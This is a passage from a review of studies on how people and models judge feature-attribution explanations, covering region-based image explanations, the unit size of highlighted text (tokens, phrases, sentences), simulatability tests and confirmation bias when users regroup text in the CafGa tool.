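The experts preferred the human-made explanation most often, but the sample is very small. The percentages fit 23, 10 and 3 choices out of 36, although four experts judging ten sets should give 40. The choices are not independent, since the same four people judged the same ten sets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping, because *CafGa* scores groups with KernelSHAP while the other two methods each score differently.

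The participants who made the explanations found the tool helpful for understanding the model, with average ratings of 6.3 out of 7 among novices and 5.8 among experts. Novices rated its ease of use at only 3.0, compared with 5.0 for experts. (In a study of 20 people using LIMEcraft, the tool for hand-drawn image segments, Hryniewska and colleagues found that those who knew LIME better gave its automatic segments lower ratings.)

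Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed more people but found no clear preference about units. They showed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company summaries of news articles, with the influential parts of each article highlighted. The practitioners chose a display that mixed sentences with smaller units 56.2% of the time and one with only sentences 43.8% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

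The same survey suggests that people can't see how faithful an explanation is. On the perturbation curves for this model and news collection, C-LIME and L-SHAP tied, and both did much better than PartitionSHAP. But the practitioners rated C-LIME significantly more faithful than L-SHAP, and their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the survey results agree with the automated tests overall, which is hard to reconcile with these two comparisons. They acknowledge that the survey measured perceived fidelity, not fidelity itself. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of texts, because the survey used only ten articles.

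A highlighted phrase is easier to read than a highlighted word, but neither explains why the text is relevant, which may be what readers want most. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied explanations of fake-review detection and found that the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. One participant asked for a short note beside each highlight to explain its relevance.

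### What people recognise

Agreement with human expectations differs from preference, and researchers can measure it without asking for opinions. Sun and colleagues compared explanations with the words that people had marked as evidence. Spans and pairs of tokens matched these words better than single tokens, which often did worse than a random choice. However, single tokens did best when the test removed the chosen words. Therefore, the explanation that looks most sensible to a person does not always best identify what the model relies on.

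For images, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people recognise a scene from the regions in an explanation. The study used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and a ResNet-152 network trained to classify scenes. In the first experiment, 24 participants saw a label such as "desert" for one second, followed by a photograph with all but 5% of its area blacked out. They pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

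The visible 5% came from XRAI, Grad-CAM or people in an earlier study, who had either outlined the relevant areas or looked at them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Source of the visible area | All images | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 1104 | 962 | 1210 | 1141 |
| Grad-CAM | 968 | 980 | 938 | 987 |
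| Eye movements | 956 | 881 | 980 | 1006 |
| Drawn outlines | 936 | 850 | 985 | 974 |

Participants responded more slowly to XRAI's regions than to any of the others, but the difference came from indoor scenes and landscapes. On photographs of objects, XRAI and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly in response time. Across the whole study, including a harder version of the task and a separate rating experiment, XRAI was easier to interpret for objects and Grad-CAM for indoor scenes and landscapes. This fits how the two methods work. An XRAI segment that follows the outline of a lighthouse shows a recognisable object, while a segment of an office may be a plain window. Grad-CAM's blobs are more likely to include parts of several objects.

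These results compare shapes of regions, not regions with pixels, since both methods produce connected areas. For evidence on regions versus pixels, Müller and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2021) with four attribution methods. People shown only parts of an image classified it more accurately when the method produced connected areas than when it produced scattered pixels. The methods ranked differently on human accuracy than on automated tests of fidelity.

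People can also recognise a scene without understanding the network. If the network identifies dining rooms by their windows, a faithful explanation shows a window, and people respond slowly. Müller and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network the same 5% of each image that people saw. People and the network largely agreed on which XRAI and Grad-CAM regions were easy to classify, but disagreed strikingly on regions chosen by people, so regions that help a person are not necessarily enough for the network.

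### Predicting what the model will do

A reader who understands a model should be able to predict its behaviour. *Why do These Match?* (2019) shows that people can find an explanation helpful even when it makes their predictions less accurate. Participants guessed which pair of images a similarity model rated as the better match. On a dataset of fashion outfits, they were less accurate with maps of the important image areas than with no explanation, yet all of them found the maps helpful. Accuracy was 56.7% with the maps alone and 70.0% when the explanation also named a visual attribute, but only 55.6% of participants found that combination helpful.

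*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a similar limit with maps from LRP, which scores single pixels. The maps helped people notice some of the features the network was sensitive to, but barely helped them predict its output for new images.

Neither study compares different units. The closest human comparison for text is the small test of HEDGE described earlier, in which people guessed a model's predictions slightly better from phrases than from LIME's single words. They were guessing the prediction being explained, which is easier than predicting the model's output for a new input. Participants in the user study in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) had a harder task, predicting a classifier's output for new combinations of image patches. That study compared different kinds of display, so it does not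 isolate the effect of unit size either.

Two studies compare units directly, but with models in place of human readers. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the one being explained, with or without explanations in its input. Spans helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons and improved the imitation by up to 7.9 F1 points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used GPT-5-mini as the reader and explained three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

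Each test in Hong and Roth's study used two questions about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini received the first question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. Most explanations were short statements built from MExGen's scores, such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence", followed by the sentence. The table shows how much the explanations changed the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

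| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Sentences appear far more useful than tokens in this test, which strongly favors sentences. According to the printed prompts, GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, so quoting a sentence supplies some of the missing text, while quoting a token supplies almost none. The sentence explanations averaged about 36 words and the token explanations 10.

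Adding a random sentence raised correct predictions for Llama by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence, so most of the gain comes from the choice of sentence rather than the extra text. But the top sentence usually contains the answer to the first question, and it may simply be a more informative part of the passage. The gain also depends on the reader, since the top sentence improved predictions for Llama by only 3.9 points when Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1.

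The results for written reasoning support the same conclusion. Llama's reasoning raised correct predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other two models by 18.2 points on average. Most of what the reader learned was therefore about the passage or the task, not about Llama. A fairer comparison of units would show the passage in every condition, highlight the same number of words, and use human readers.

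### Regrouping until the explanation fits

A tool that lets people choose the groups also lets them keep changing the groups until the explanation matches what they already believed. *CafGa*'s worked example shows how naturally this can happen. GPT-4o mini correctly advised against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer does not want to eat raw meat. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones, but the user wanted to know whether tartare being the only dish had affected the model's answer. The user therefore separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" and reran the explanation. The new phrases scored high, and the displayed fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

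Boyle and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model followed the correct reasoning. But fidelity can rise by about as much just because the units are smaller. In the example of "dreadful", the area under *CafGa*'s deletion curve (higher is better) would be 0.80 for the sentence and 0.99 for the word if the curve stays flat until the unit is gone. Both explanations found the right place. The higher score in the restaurant example shows that the user had located the influential words more precisely, but not that the model combined them the way the user had in mind.

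Boyle and colleagues include the fidelity score partly to reduce confirmation bias, and it offers some protection. If removing a phrase the user isolated doesn't change the model's output, the phrase's score should stay near zero however strongly the user believes it matters. The score is less useful when a group contains both the real cause and the one the user expected.

Suppose a model has learned to treat the restaurant name "Rosa's" as a sign of a positive review. A user who expects the model to respond to praise groups the words "Rosa's staff were friendly". In a 100-word review, this group has a deletion score of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for "Rosa's" alone. The user sees a high score for a phrase of praise and has no reason to test the name separately.

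Someone who tries many groupings and keeps the best score will also benefit from lucky errors. *CafGa* usually estimates each probability from ten model responses, so if the true probability is 0.5, a single estimate has a typical error of 0.16. Averaging over the curve reduces this noise but doesn't remove the advantage. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge some circularity, because both the explanation and the test rely on removing parts of the text.

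The study did not test whether the fidelity score changes what users conclude. Researchers could test this by training a model with a known shortcut, such as the restaurant name, and giving users a plausible but wrong idea of how it works. Half would see the fidelity score while regrouping and half would not, and researchers would compare how many in each half found the shortcut. In the meantime, users can split the highest-scoring group once more before accepting it. In the example, this would separate "Rosa's" from "friendly" and show that the praise had no effect.
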